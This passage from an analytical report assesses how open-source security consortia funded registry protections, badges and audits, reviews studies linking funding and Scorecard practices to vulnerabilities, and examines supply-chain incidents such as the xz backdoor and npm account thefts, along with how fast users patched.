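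OpenSSF said it had worked with several registries on security features, including the trusted publishing that npm, NuGet and Rust's crates.io released in 2025. Alpha-Omega also contributed by paying the salary of Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, who wrote guides based on PyPI's experience. According to Alpha-Omega, the proposals at NuGet and crates.io drew on these guides. The other registries might well have adopted trusted publishing without them, since PyPI had already shown that it worked, but they would have had to solve more of the problems themselves.

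Whether to use trusted publishing is still mostly up to each project, and adoption spreads slowly. In Alpha-Omega's work on Apache Airflow, for example, Airflow's maintainers picked 16 of their 719 dependencies to contact first, and some of these adopted trusted publishing after personal conversations. The effort was worthwhile if one of the 16 was a likely target, but at that rate the method would take decades to reach all of npm.

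Signing went furthest where one organisation built every package itself, as at Homebrew, a service many Mac users use to install programs. With Alpha-Omega's money, Trail of Bits added signed records of where and how each Homebrew package was built. These now cover every package in Homebrew's official index, and Alpha-Omega called Homebrew the first major packaging system to achieve that. The same grant paid for improvements to the Python version of Sigstore, OpenSSF's signing service, which made similar records possible on PyPI. PyPI has these records only for projects whose developers publish in a way that produces them.

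Sigstore makes signing easier because developers don't have to look after a secret key for years. It links each signature to an identity, such as a GitHub workflow, and records it in a public log. By the end of 2024, 62,618 GitHub projects were using it, about 40 times the number with a passing badge. The difference is probably because build tools can add signatures without further effort from the maintainer. A signature protects users only if their software checks it, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many people check them. Trail of Bits also built a way for Homebrew users to check signatures.

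The table summarises who made each change and what the consortia paid for.

| Change | Who made it | Who it covers | Consortium's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login on GitHub | GitHub | Developers who contribute code there | GitHub is a member of OpenSSF and did the work itself |
| Two-factor login on npm | GitHub | At first, maintainers of the most popular packages | The same |
| Two-factor login on PyPI | Python Software Foundation | Everyone who publishes there | None directly; Amazon Web Services, a member of OpenSSF, paid the engineer |
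| Trusted publishing | PyPI, then npm, NuGet and crates.io | Projects that choose it | Alpha-Omega paid the author of the guides, and OpenSSF worked with the registries |
| Signed build records | Homebrew | Every package in the official index | Alpha-Omega paid Trail of Bits |
| Signed build records | PyPI | Projects that publish in a suitable way | Alpha-Omega paid for part of the software |

All of these rules concern logins, keys and signatures, which a central service can control. A registry can refuse an upload from an account without a second login step, but it can't supply a second person to read the code. Code review, prompt fixes and regular maintenance take people's time, and npm's projects did badly on these practices in both studies. Central rules have probably raised the baseline a good deal for account security but not much for code quality.

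### Common settings at the Eclipse Foundation

A foundation that hosts many projects can go further than a registry because it controls the repositories. The Eclipse Foundation hosts more than 400 projects and manages their repository settings with a tool called Otterdog, which Alpha-Omega initially funded. Otterdog applies the settings recorded in each project's file, and the security team can see and correct any repository that differs from it. In 2024 the team measured and enforced its policies on 81% of the foundation's repositories, and two-factor login covered all of them.

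According to the Eclipse Foundation (2025), Otterdog covered more than 240 GitHub organisations (groups of repositories under one owner) by December 2025. That year the team added standard security policies to hundreds of projects and strengthened branch protection. By comparison, only 3.2% of npm packages had a security policy file in 2022. The Eclipse projects got theirs because a few paid people sent them the file and, where necessary, proposed the change to each project's developers.

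OpenSSF's Allstar tool works on the same principle. It lets an organisation's administrators choose security settings and then checks every repository against them. At the end of 2024, about 500 installations covered 42,361 repositories, or roughly 85 each. The add-on that runs Scorecard inside a repository had 7,600 installations, and maintainers usually have to install it one project at a time.

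This approach depends on an organisation with the authority to set rules and the staff to help people follow them. Alpha-Omega was still paying for Eclipse's work on settings in 2025, several years after its first grant. Most packages on npm belong to individuals who aren't bound by any foundation's rules, so nobody could apply Otterdog to them.

### The OSPS Baseline

OpenSSF published the Open Source Project Security Baseline (OSPS Baseline) on 25 February 2025. It sets minimum requirements in eight areas, such as login security, builds and vulnerability handling, at three levels for projects of increasing maturity. Unlike the original badge, it has no suggestions. It is also shorter and concentrates on security, while many of the badge's criteria concern general software quality.

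Wheeler announced in February 2026 that projects could earn a badge for each level of the OSPS Baseline on the same website as the older badge. Projects again supply most of the answers themselves, although the software fills in some and can override some false ones. OpenSSF had just released a new version of the requirements, dated 19 February 2026, but the site still used the one from October 2025. The site first marks new requirements as "future" criteria so that projects don't lose their badges every time the list changes.

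By late 2026 the OSPS Baseline had a working badge and regular revisions, but it was too new to have had much effect on typical projects. OpenSSF reported scanning more than 20,000 repositories in 2025 and listed the figure under the group that maintains the Baseline, but those repositories did not necessarily meet it. Like the older badge, its main weakness is that maintainers have to volunteer. Wider use is most likely to come from companies, which will soon have a legal reason to ask for it.

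### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes companies responsible for the security of the software and connected devices they sell in the EU, including any open-source parts. They must choose components carefully, fix vulnerabilities and supply security updates. The Act largely exempts volunteers who publish code without making a business of it. Foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties as "stewards", such as having a security policy and cooperating with the authorities.

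The Act became law in late 2024 and applies in stages. Under the adopted timetable, companies have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties, including those most likely to change how open-source projects work, begin on 11 December 2027.

The Act could raise the baseline because companies need evidence that the projects they use are secure. A company with a product like Airflow has to check hundreds of dependencies. The easiest way is to look for a checklist that each project has already completed, and OpenSSF designed one, the OSPS Baseline, to match the requirements of the Act and other standards. Companies might then pay projects to meet the list or send engineers to help. They might also just send questionnaires, which volunteers would be entitled to ignore.

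The consortia have had mixed views of the law. Arun Gupta, who chaired OpenSSF's board in 2024, expected it to have unintended consequences for small businesses and open-source communities. OpenSSF nevertheless joined the European Commission's expert group on the Act, helped write the technical standards, and published a guide for developers. The Eclipse Foundation started a working group in April 2024 to help open-source projects and companies comply.

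Early interest in the Act was strong. OpenSSF opened a free course on it in April 2025, and 5,539 people had enrolled by 22 October. Its long-established and heavily promoted course on writing secure software had 7,198 enrolments in the year up to that date.

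## Whether funding and secure practices go with better security

For a consortium's money to improve security, it has to lead projects to adopt secure practices, such as code review, and those practices have to lead to fewer flaws or faster fixes. Researchers have examined both steps across thousands of packages, but nearly all of them compared different projects at one point in time. This makes it hard to separate the effects of the money or the practices from what well-run projects would have done anyway.

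### Funded packages on PyPI and npm

Meyers, Brackett and Scott (2024), in *O\$\$ Security*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, took 1,000 of the most popular packages from each of PyPI and npm. They ran two programs on each package's GitHub repository. Scorecard rated its practices, and a tool called funder-finder looked for signs of money from six sources:

- GitHub Sponsors, paid to the organisation behind the project
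- GitHub Sponsors, paid to any of its top three contributors
- Tidelift, a company that passes money from corporate users to maintainers
- Open Collective, a fundraising site
- NumFOCUS, a nonprofit that supports scientific software
- Google Summer of Code, which pays newcomers to work on a project

Funder-finder detects whether a project or developer has funding, but not how much. A developer with one small sponsor counts as funded, while a project that a dozen salaried engineers maintain for their employer can count as unfunded. The tool also doesn't check for grants from the CII, OpenSSF or Alpha-Omega. Meyers and colleagues chose to study general funding because they thought it was already fairly clear that paying for an audit or a security tool can work.

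| Source of funding | PyPI packages | PyPI average score | npm packages | npm average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.17 | | 4.30 |
| Any | | 5.58 | | 4.26 |
| GitHub Sponsors, organisation | 67 | 6.01 | 53 | 5.68 |
| GitHub Sponsors, individual | 243 | 5.52 | 496 | 4.31 |
| Tidelift | 50 | 6.55 | 185 | 4.34 |
| Open Collective | 36 | 6.36 | 122 | 5.42 |

On PyPI, every kind of funding in the table went with a significantly higher score. On npm, only organisational sponsorship and Open Collective did, and funded packages as a whole scored no better than the rest. The PyPI gap of 0.41 points is small. By comparison, if Scorecard reaches a conclusion on all 18 checks, fully passing one more check weighted 7.5, such as the one for an automatic updater, adds 0.71 points.

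The 81 packages with two or more funders account for about 86% of the PyPI gap. They averaged about 6.5, while the 214 with a single funder averaged 5.25, hardly more than the unfunded ones. A project with several funders is probably well known, with many contributors and someone who has time to apply for money, all of which would raise its score even without a grant.

Meyers and colleagues reported a similar pattern on npm, where packages with three funders averaged 5.35. I would not rely on this result because the figures are inconsistent.

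By that breakdown, 868 npm packages had a total of 1,337 funders, but the count by type of funder adds up to only 877. The breakdown also implies an average of 4.47 for funded packages, not 4.26. Perhaps one count covers packages and the other repositories, which can each hold several packages.

The individual checks are more informative than the totals. Tidelift's npm packages scored 6.5 points higher than unfunded ones on having a security policy, which Tidelift's terms require. They scored 3.7 points lower on using an automatic updater and 1.3 lower on branch protection, so their total was no better. The payments seem to have led maintainers to add the required policy but changed little else. Funded packages did no better than unfunded ones on code review in either registry.

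Meyers and colleagues answered "kind of" to the question of whether more money means better security. They thought it about as likely that good practices attract funding as that funding improves practices. As evidence that the money sometimes comes first, they cited a report by Tidelift, which paid 26 projects to improve particular Scorecard results. Over 20 months the projects' scores rose steadily, while those of a vaguely defined comparison group stayed level or fell. That is what one would expect from paying people to raise a score. The gains may not last, since about 55% of the paid group were neutral about continuing the work without the payments or unlikely to do so.

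### What maintainers report about pay

Tidelift (2024) reported that paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to adopt important security and maintenance practices. The DevOps.com article *Survey Finds Compensation Drives Better Open Source Software Security Behavior* reports that, among the roughly 400 maintainers surveyed, paid ones were more likely to use two-factor login (76% to 68%) and static analysis (75% to 59%) and to supply fixes for vulnerabilities (70% to 54%). These are relative leads of 12%, 27% and 30%, so the 55% figure must come from wider gaps in other practices or from a different way of combining the results.

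The answers on two-factor login are also hard to believe. GitHub had made it compulsory the year before, yet almost a third of unpaid maintainers did not report using it. Some may have used other platforms, or thought the question was about their project's rules.

Tidelift has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells companies a service that pays maintainers. In its 2024 impact report, it used both this survey and the Atlantic Council study to argue for paying maintainers. Tidelift's contracts would have required any respondents it paid to follow some of these practices. Paid maintainers also tend to work on larger projects, and the published comparison doesn't adjust for project size.

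An earlier survey, the Linux Foundation and Harvard's *Report on the 2020 FOSS Contributor Survey*, is less encouraging for funders. It covered nearly 1,200 contributors, about half of whom were already paid for open-source work. On average, respondents spent 2.27% of their contributing time on security, had little desire to spend more, and ranked money low among their motives. The two surveys are compatible if general pay leads developers to do more of the work they already like, while security work gets done when somebody pays for it specifically.

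### Following funded projects over time

In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026) used a better design to test what funding changes. The study covers 12 repositories that received contracts from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund: five for PyPI, three for Ruby's package registry, three for the Fortran programming language and one for curl. Domenech Burin works for the agency that runs the fund.

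The comparison group was 62 unfunded repositories with similar popularity and numbers of dependents. A statistical model estimated the changes in activity over time that these repositories shared, then combined them with each funded repository's own history to predict its activity without the money. The estimated effect is the difference between actual and predicted activity. Because the contracts started at different times, one outside event is unlikely to explain all the differences. The study of OpenSSL lacked this protection because it relied on a single date.

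Commits were 144% above the prediction, merged changes 176% and newly opened issues 249%. The numbers of contributors and closed issues did not change measurably, so the same people apparently did more work, and their backlog may have grown.

Releases were about 48% below the prediction, with a 5.9% probability of a gap that large arising by chance. Domenech Burin treated this as no effect, although it passes the loosest significance threshold the study uses. The model fitted past releases poorly, so the fall may be noise. A real fall would matter because most users receive a security fix only when a project releases a new version.

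The estimates are rough, as Domenech Burin acknowledged, and they measure activity, not security. Alpha-Omega and Amazon Web Services were also paying security staff at the Python Software Foundation in these years, and their work on PyPI would appear in the same figures.

Smaller sums seem to have less effect. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021), a study of GitHub Sponsors, found a short-term rise in developers' commits after sponsorship but no lasting growth. A developer's earlier activity explained more than 80% of the variation. This fits the Atlantic Council's figures, in which sponsorship of individuals was most weakly linked to Scorecard results on PyPI and not linked to them on npm.

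### Why better practices went with more flaws in 2022

In 2022, Zahan and colleagues studied 2,422 npm and PyPI packages and found that those with higher Scorecard totals had more reported vulnerabilities. They estimated that each additional point was associated with half a vulnerability more. The score explained only 4% of the variation between packages, and there are several reasons not to conclude that good practices cause flaws.

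The sample included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so it excluded any that good practices had kept free of reported flaws. Those packages would have been the best evidence that practices help. The packages in the sample were also very popular, averaging 72 million downloads a year, and popular code attracts more people looking for flaws.

Timing is another problem, because the researchers compared a package's recent practices with every flaw ever reported in it. Measured this way, OpenSSL's better practices after Heartbleed would be matched with a long list of flaws, most of them older than the improvements.

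The public vulnerability databases are also incomplete. Zahan and colleagues cited a study that used five detection methods on OpenMRS, a medical-records system, and found 1,047 vulnerabilities when the system had 11 CVEs.

They nevertheless recommended four practices as the most important for reducing vulnerabilities: active maintenance, code review, branch protection and a security policy. They based this mostly on how much each practice helped to predict the number of vulnerabilities. A practice can be a good predictor because projects that follow it have more vulnerabilities, so this evidence can't support the advice. The best model explained only 12% of the variation.

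### A larger study with the opposite result

Zahan and Williams avoided several of these problems in their 2025 study of npm repositories. They included packages without vulnerabilities, adjusted for size, age, downloads and numbers of contributors and dependencies, and counted only flaws that were still open when they measured the practices. This time, higher scores were associated with fewer vulnerabilities.

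The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies counted different things. The 2022 count rises whenever somebody finds a flaw, even if the maintainers fix it the same day, while the 2025 count falls once the flaw is fixed. The 2025 count also includes flaws inherited from dependencies, which a maintainer can often remove just by updating the dependency. Abandoned packages accumulate these flaws over time, so the 2025 count largely measures neglect.

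Zahan and Williams also measured how long packages took to adopt new versions of their dependencies and to replace versions with known vulnerabilities. In a regression, higher scores went with shorter times for both. The result for vulnerable dependencies changed when they used propensity score matching, which compares packages that looked equally likely to have a high score.

An invented example shows why matching can reverse a result. Suppose 200 packages take the following average times to replace a vulnerable dependency.

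| | High Scorecard score | Low Scorecard score |
|---|---|---|
| Large projects | 80 packages, 500 days | 20 packages, 450 days |
| Small projects | 20 packages, 1,300 days | 80 packages, 1,250 days |
| All projects | 660 days | 1,090 days |

High scorers are 50 days slower than low scorers among both large and small projects. They look 430 days faster overall because most of them are large, and large projects are faster whatever their score. Matching avoids this problem by pairing each high scorer with a low scorer that had about the same chance of a high score, known as the propensity score. Here that chance is 80% for a large project and 20% for a small one, so matching compares projects of the same size.

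Zahan and Williams compared packages above the median Scorecard total with packages below it, using a propensity score that combined the traits they had adjusted for into one number. Packages above the median took 74.7 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies, about 7% of the 1,085-day average.

The delay appeared among small, old projects, while high scorers were faster among larger, newer and more popular ones. Zahan and Williams suggested that secure practices may be a burden for small projects. A team that reviews every change may also take longer to accept an update. The effect on repair time is unsettled, because repair times were available for only 15% of the packages and the study's abstract gives repairs as 216.8 days *faster*, apparently from a different version of the analysis.

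Matching can't adjust for unmeasured differences between projects. If maintainers who care about security tend both to turn on branch protection and to update promptly, the two will be correlated even if branch protection has no effect on updates.

### Two problems with the vulnerability figure

The fall in open vulnerabilities is partly circular because Zahan and Williams counted them with Scorecard's own vulnerability check, which is also one of the 18 checks in the overall score. They describe that score as an average of all 18 and mention no step that removes the vulnerability check. A package with ten or more open vulnerabilities scores 0 on the check instead of 10, so its overall score is lower than that of a package with identical practices and no open vulnerabilities.

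The size of this effect depends on how many checks count toward the total. Most npm repositories have no conclusive result on the three workflow checks, and without those, the vulnerability check alone can move the total by about 0.9 points. That is a large shift because, according to the study, 90% of the repositories scored 3.6 or less. Recomputing each total without the vulnerability check and rerunning the analysis would fix this. Update and repair times don't have this problem, since neither is part of the score.

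The researchers also seem to have misread the size of the effect. Their regression gave a coefficient of −1.4, which they interpreted as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point. But the model has a log link, meaning that it predicts the logarithm of the expected count:

$$\log E[V] = a - 1.4\,S$$

Here $V$ is the number of open vulnerabilities, $S$ is the Scorecard total and $a$ stands for everything else in the model. Adding a point to $S$ subtracts 1.4 from the logarithm, which multiplies the expected count by $e^{-1.4}$, or about 0.25. A package with 16 expected vulnerabilities would drop to about 4, not to 14.6. (The model treats some packages with no vulnerabilities separately, so the ratio applies to the rest.)

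The corrected figure is much larger and harder to believe. By that figure, two extra points would remove 94% of open vulnerabilities, which a security policy and an automatic updater are unlikely to do. Circular scoring and the difference between live and abandoned packages probably explain a good part of the apparent effect.

The units of the matched estimates are also unclear. Zahan and Williams reported −0.5 for the time to adopt updates. If the unit is days, the difference is negligible beside an average of 634 days. If they first converted the times to logarithms, as one passage suggests, the estimate means about 39% less time.

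### Joining the two links

Multiplying the funding and practice results together doesn't give a valid estimate of funding's effect on vulnerabilities. Funded PyPI packages scored 0.41 points higher, which would mean about 44% fewer open vulnerabilities at the corrected ratio. But an active, well-organised project attracts money, scores well and updates its dependencies, so the same cause could produce both correlations. The link between practices and vulnerabilities also comes from npm alone, where funded packages scored no higher than unfunded ones.

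The evidence linking funding to secure practices is strongest for specific tasks that maintainers are paid to do, such as adopting the security policies Tidelift requires. There is reasonable evidence that maintained packages have fewer known flaws, but little evidence that adopting a particular practice would reduce them.

### What would show cause

Assigning funding at random would deal with the unmeasured differences between projects. The Atlantic Council study proposed such a trial but warned that it would be expensive and that many projects have no obvious person to pay. A consortium with more good applicants than money could run one fairly cheaply by funding the few projects it considers essential, rejecting the weak applications and drawing lots among the rest. Alpha-Omega doubts that anyone can rank projects finely, so choosing among similar projects by lot would make the selection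 little worse.

The main obstacle to a trial is the number of projects it would need. Suppose Scorecard totals have a standard deviation of 1.5 points across projects, which is a guess. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.41-point effect, a trial would need about $16 \times (1.5/0.41)^2$, or 214 projects in each group. Taking each project's earlier score into account would reduce this to about 77 if the earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.8. Alpha-Omega funds too few projects a year for this, but GitHub's fund has supported more than enough.

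A funder that won't let chance decide which projects get grants can stagger the grants instead. It would choose all the projects at the start, fund some in the first year and the rest in the second, and compare the first group with those still waiting. This works best if the order is random, because otherwise the most urgent cases will probably go first. Scorecard's weekly results already provide the data on security practices for both designs, so the funder would only have to publish the dates of its grants.

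Vulnerability counts would still be misleading, as they were for OpenSSL. A better measure is to search all the projects, funded or not, in the same way a year after the grants and compare the flaws found in code written since the grants. Hundreds of audits would cost far more than the grants, but AI tools now make a uniform search affordable. The funder would have to send the findings to both funded and unfunded projects and help them fix the flaws.

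Domenech Burin identified another good comparison group: projects that the German agency had shortlisted but could not afford to fund. The study couldn't use them, because the applicants had not consented to the use of their data for research. Funders could ask for that consent on the application form.

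## Whether later crises struck projects the consortia had covered

Later failures are a rough test of how well the consortia chose which projects to help. Eight of the best-known failures hit widely used software between December 2021 and March 2026. None of the three consortia seems to have announced a grant to any of the affected projects, or an audit of their code, beforehand. But a code audit would not have prevented five of the eight, in which attackers used a stolen account or key to publish malicious versions. In a sixth, the attacker was one of the project's own maintainers.

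### How the censuses ranked software

The CII made the first systematic attempt to choose which projects to fund in 2015, when it launched a census that automatically collected data on open-source projects and gave each one a risk score. Emily Ratliff, who had just taken on a leading role at the CII, hoped it would speed up decisions on grants, according to Linux Today's *Linux Foundation’s CII Now Assessing Open-Source Project Risk*. *Open Source Software Projects Needing Security Investments* (Wheeler and Khakimov, 2015) laid the groundwork. A project scored higher if it had few recent contributors, a history of CVEs, many users, code in C or C++, or direct contact with the network. The census covered packages in Debian, so it included the components of an operating system but few of the libraries that companies build into their own programs. Most of the CII grants on public record after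 mid-2015 are renewals, so the census may have changed its choices less than Ratliff hoped.

The Linux Foundation and Harvard ranked software packages by use instead of risk. They published preliminary results in February 2020, a full census in March 2022 and a third in December 2024. Companies that scan software for their customers supplied records of the packages they had found, and the researchers put these counts on a common scale. A library with 10,000 corporate users and fifty paid engineers would therefore rank above one with 9,000 users and a single volunteer, although the second probably needs help more.

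The two approaches missed different kinds of software. The ten most-used packages outside JavaScript in the 2020 results included two Java logging packages, SLF4J and Logback, but not Log4j. The Harvard censuses covered the libraries inside applications, so they were a poor guide to system software such as xz Utils, which compresses files on most versions of Linux.

The lists were better at identifying targets in npm. The 2022 census listed React, axios and debug among the ten npm packages that companies most often used directly, and all three later had a crisis. In 2020, more than five years before the main npm attacks, the researchers had also warned that seven of the ten most-used packages were in individual developers' accounts, which are usually easier to break into than a company's. The warning did not lead to grants, probably because Alpha-Omega mostly funds foundations that can hire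 staff, and a package in one person's account has no such organisation behind it.

### Eight failures

| Crisis | What failed | Place in the censuses | Protection beforehand | Consortium work closest to the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j, December 2021 | Coding flaw | Not in the 2020 top ten | Apache's normal review of changes | Audits, training |
| xz Utils, March 2024 | Backdoor planted by a maintainer | Outside the Harvard censuses | Fuzzing by OSS-Fuzz | Signed build records |
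| Nx, August 2025 | Flawed workflow, then a stolen key | Not in the 2022 npm top ten | Two-factor login, which the key bypassed | Scorecard's check for dangerous workflows |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | Stolen account | debug in the 2022 npm top ten | Two-factor login | Work on login security |
| Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025 | Stolen keys | Hundreds of packages, few of them famous | Varied | Trusted publishing |
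| React, December 2025 | Coding flaw | In the 2022 npm top ten | Meta's engineers | Audits, training |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, March 2026 | Stolen key | Too new for the 2022 census | Two-factor login, which the key bypassed | Trusted publishing, pinned dependencies |
| axios, March 2026 | Stolen account | In the 2022 npm top ten | Two-factor login, trusted publishing | Trusted publishing |

Badges are harder to check than grants, but a passing badge would have done little to prevent the account thefts, since only the gold level required two-factor login.

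Audits and training were designed for coding flaws like Log4Shell, but the Cyber Safety Review Board pointed out that even if someone had found the flaw before November 2021, every user would still have had to install the fix. Finding it earlier would mainly have allowed a calmer release than Apache's. Apache's developers worked on the fix in public from 29 November and posted a candidate version on 6 December, three days before the leak. The Chinese company that disclosed the flaw had analysed that candidate, so it may well have learned of the flaw by reading the fix, though the Board could not confirm this.

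Log4Shell was an accident, but the xz backdoor took more than two years of planning. Lasse Collin had maintained xz Utils largely alone. In late 2021 someone calling themselves Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The next year several other accounts, probably fictitious, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should share the work. Collin gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

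Version 5.6.0 of xz, released in February 2024, contained the backdoor. Jia Tan had hidden it in compressed files that looked like test data. A build script extracted it when someone compiled the program, but the line that triggered the extraction was only in the release archive, not the public repository. On some versions of Linux, the program that handles remote logins loads xz's library, so anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands on those machines. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test system were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor on 29 March. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

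Several tools developed with consortium support would have missed the xz backdoor. OSS-Fuzz was testing xz, but Jia Tan had become the contact for its reports in 2023 and later got OSS-Fuzz to switch off a feature the backdoor would rely on. Fuzzing would probably have missed the backdoor anyway, because OSS-Fuzz compiled the code in the repository, where the crucial line was missing. Reproducible builds would not have helped much either, since anyone who compiled the release archive would have got the same backdoored program. A signed record linking the archive to the repository would have been more useful. It would have exposed the extra line, or forced Jia Tan to put it in the repository, where somebody might have read it.

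Jia Tan's arrival would also have improved xz's score on any measure that rewards activity or a second contributor, including the CII's census and parts of Scorecard. Paying a trusted second maintainer might have helped more than measurement, because Jia Tan exploited the fact that Collin had too much work and no colleague. But a funder would have had to pick xz from thousands of similar projects, and the Harvard rankings gave no reason to.

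### Stolen accounts and keys

The npm and PyPI attacks are closer to what the consortia had worked on since 2022. In September 2025 Josh Junon, who maintained chalk, debug and other small npm packages, received a fake npm email asking for an update to the account's two-factor login. Junon entered a password and a one-time code on a fake site, and the attackers immediately used them to publish malicious versions of 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The code redirected cryptocurrency payments in web browsers, but the thieves seem to have earned almost nothing before maintainers removed it a few hours later. A hardware key or passkey would have stopped the attack because it works only on the genuine site.

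Other attackers stole the keys that automated workflows use to publish packages. Nx, a tool for building large JavaScript projects, had a workflow that copied the title of any proposed change into a command, nearly the same mistake that Zahan and colleagues had used to test Scorecard. Nx's developers had already removed the workflow from the main copy of their code, but it remained in an old branch, so a Scorecard scan of the main copy would have missed it.

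Shai-Hulud, which the security company Sonatype described as self-replicating malware, searched infected computers for npm keys and used them to add itself to the victim's other packages. It infected hundreds of packages in September 2025 and hundreds more in November. Trusted publishing, which was optional, would have left the malware far fewer keys to steal.

Attackers stole the PyPI key of LiteLLM, a Python library for connecting programs to AI models, by planting malicious code in Trivy. LiteLLM's build system automatically ran Trivy, a popular vulnerability scanner. Scorecard gives higher scores to projects that specify an exact version of each build tool, a practice that would probably have protected LiteLLM.

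Attackers tricked a maintainer of axios, a library that programs use to exchange data with web servers, into installing malware, then published from the maintainer's account. Axios normally released new versions through trusted publishing, a safer method, but this gave little protection because the older method of publishing directly from an account was still available.

The consortia had identified the right weaknesses in registries, but most of the protections were optional or had gaps. The attacks support paying for changes at registries, but suggest that these changes help less when maintainers can ignore them.

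### Coding flaws in well-funded projects

React and the Java runtime are different because large companies pay people to develop them. Meta created React for building web pages. In December 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw in it that let attackers run their own code on some servers with a single request.

Java4Shell, a vulnerability from November 2026, is in the Java runtime, the program that runs all Java software. According to CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026), the people who found it used it to take over Jira, a project management tool, and Keycloak, a login system, without a password. It affects every vendor's builds of Java 17.0.6 and later, and a special build of Java 8, but only on servers with certain recent Intel and AMD processors.

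Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*, reported attempts to exploit Java4Shell but no confirmed success by 19 November. CrowdSec, which sells protection against such attacks, had seen no mass exploitation by the end of the month. It also listed similarly named flaws from the previous weeks, PHP2Shell and Ruby2Shell. These cases are a reason to doubt that any grant a consortium could afford would have ruled out coding flaws, since the Java runtime has received far more paid work than any volunteer project.

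### How quickly users patched

Users patched Heartbleed quickly without any consortium's help. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable at first. All but five of the top 100 sites installed the fix within 24 hours. After two days, 11% of the encrypted sites were still vulnerable, so at least half of the affected ones had already patched. Patching stalled after about two weeks. The scanner reported 6.5% to 10.5% of vulnerable servers as safe, so the true shares were slightly higher.

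Few of the slower sites also replaced the keys that attackers might have stolen. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those reused the old key, which made the replacement useless.

Fixes for Log4Shell took much longer to spread. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) studied libraries in Maven Central, the main Java registry, that had depended on a vulnerable Log4j. It counted a library as affected if its newest version still did. The share of affected libraries fell to 65% in three months and to 50% in 308 days. After 15 months, 392 of the 973 popular GitHub projects the study found using Log4j still had a vulnerable version.

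Download figures cover a longer period, but they come from Sonatype, which sells tools that block vulnerable components. In January 2022, nearly half of Log4j downloads were vulnerable, according to IT Pro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*. SC Media's *Vulnerable instances of Log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* gives 40% for 2022 and 13% for late 2024. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* again gives about 13% for 2025, or some 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. Woollacott's *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (2026) reports the newest figure, one in ten.

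| Bug | Time since disclosure | What the figure counts | Still vulnerable | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | 2 days | Encrypted sites in the top million | 11% | Durumeric and colleagues |
| Heartbleed | Almost 2 months | Encrypted sites in the top million | 3% | Durumeric and colleagues |
| Log4Shell | 3 months | Libraries that had used a vulnerable Log4j | 65% | *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* |
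| Log4Shell | 10 months | Libraries that had used a vulnerable Log4j | 50% | *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* |
| Log4Shell | 15 months | Popular GitHub projects using Log4j | 40% | *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* |
| Log4Shell | Almost 3 years | Log4j downloads | 13% | Sonatype (vendor), in SC Media |
| Log4Shell | 4 years | Log4j downloads | 13% | Sonatype (vendor) |
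| Log4Shell | 5 years | Log4j downloads | 10% | Sonatype (vendor), in Woollacott |

SC Media described the 13% as a share of active installations, but download counts can't establish that. One automated build can download the same old file hundreds of times a month, and some programs that include the file may never expose the flaw to an attacker. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026) cites Infosecurity Magazine for a rough figure of 125,000 servers that were still potentially vulnerable in December 2023.

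The table can't show whether the consortia made patching faster, because the measures differ and the two libraries reach users in different ways. A server usually has one shared copy of OpenSSL, which is updated by the operating system's supplier, and anyone can test a website for Heartbleed from outside. Log4j is packed inside other programs, often several layers deep.

Java developers usually name a single version of each library they need. Only about 1% of the dependency records in the 2023 study gave a range of versions, which would have let the next build pick up a fix automatically. With a single version, someone has to edit the number and publish a new release, and then everybody who depends on that release has to do the same. Fifteen months after disclosure, developers were still publishing library versions that included a vulnerable Log4j, and 94% of those versions got it through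 another library.

Open-source projects were not the slowest to update Log4j. Most of those in *Advanced Vulnerability Scanning for Open Source Software* (2026) released a version with a fixed Log4j within a week, taking 5.83 days on average. Arduino IDE, a programming tool for hobbyists, took 12 days. Some of the delay came from Apache's first fix, which was incomplete.

Dependent packages are usually much slower. *Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) found that they took a median of 151 days to adopt a fix that was already available when the flaw became public. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and Tian, 2026) followed 832 vulnerabilities and found a median delay of 10.4 days where projects had set up GitHub's Dependabot to propose new versions, and 110.6 days where they hadn't. Only 8.5% of the updates came from projects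 with that setting. Developers who turn it on are probably more attentive already, which would explain part of the difference. Even so, the setting is easy to turn on, and OpenSSF could do more to promote it than award points in Scorecard.

Telling operators that their machines are vulnerable also helps. Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, Durumeric and colleagues began contacting the operators of about 150,000 vulnerable machines in two waves, so that they could compare the first group with those not yet contacted. The patching rate was 47% higher among the operators they had contacted. A consortium could pay for such campaigns after each major flaw, although nobody has a complete list of whom to contact about Log4j.

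### Who coordinated each response

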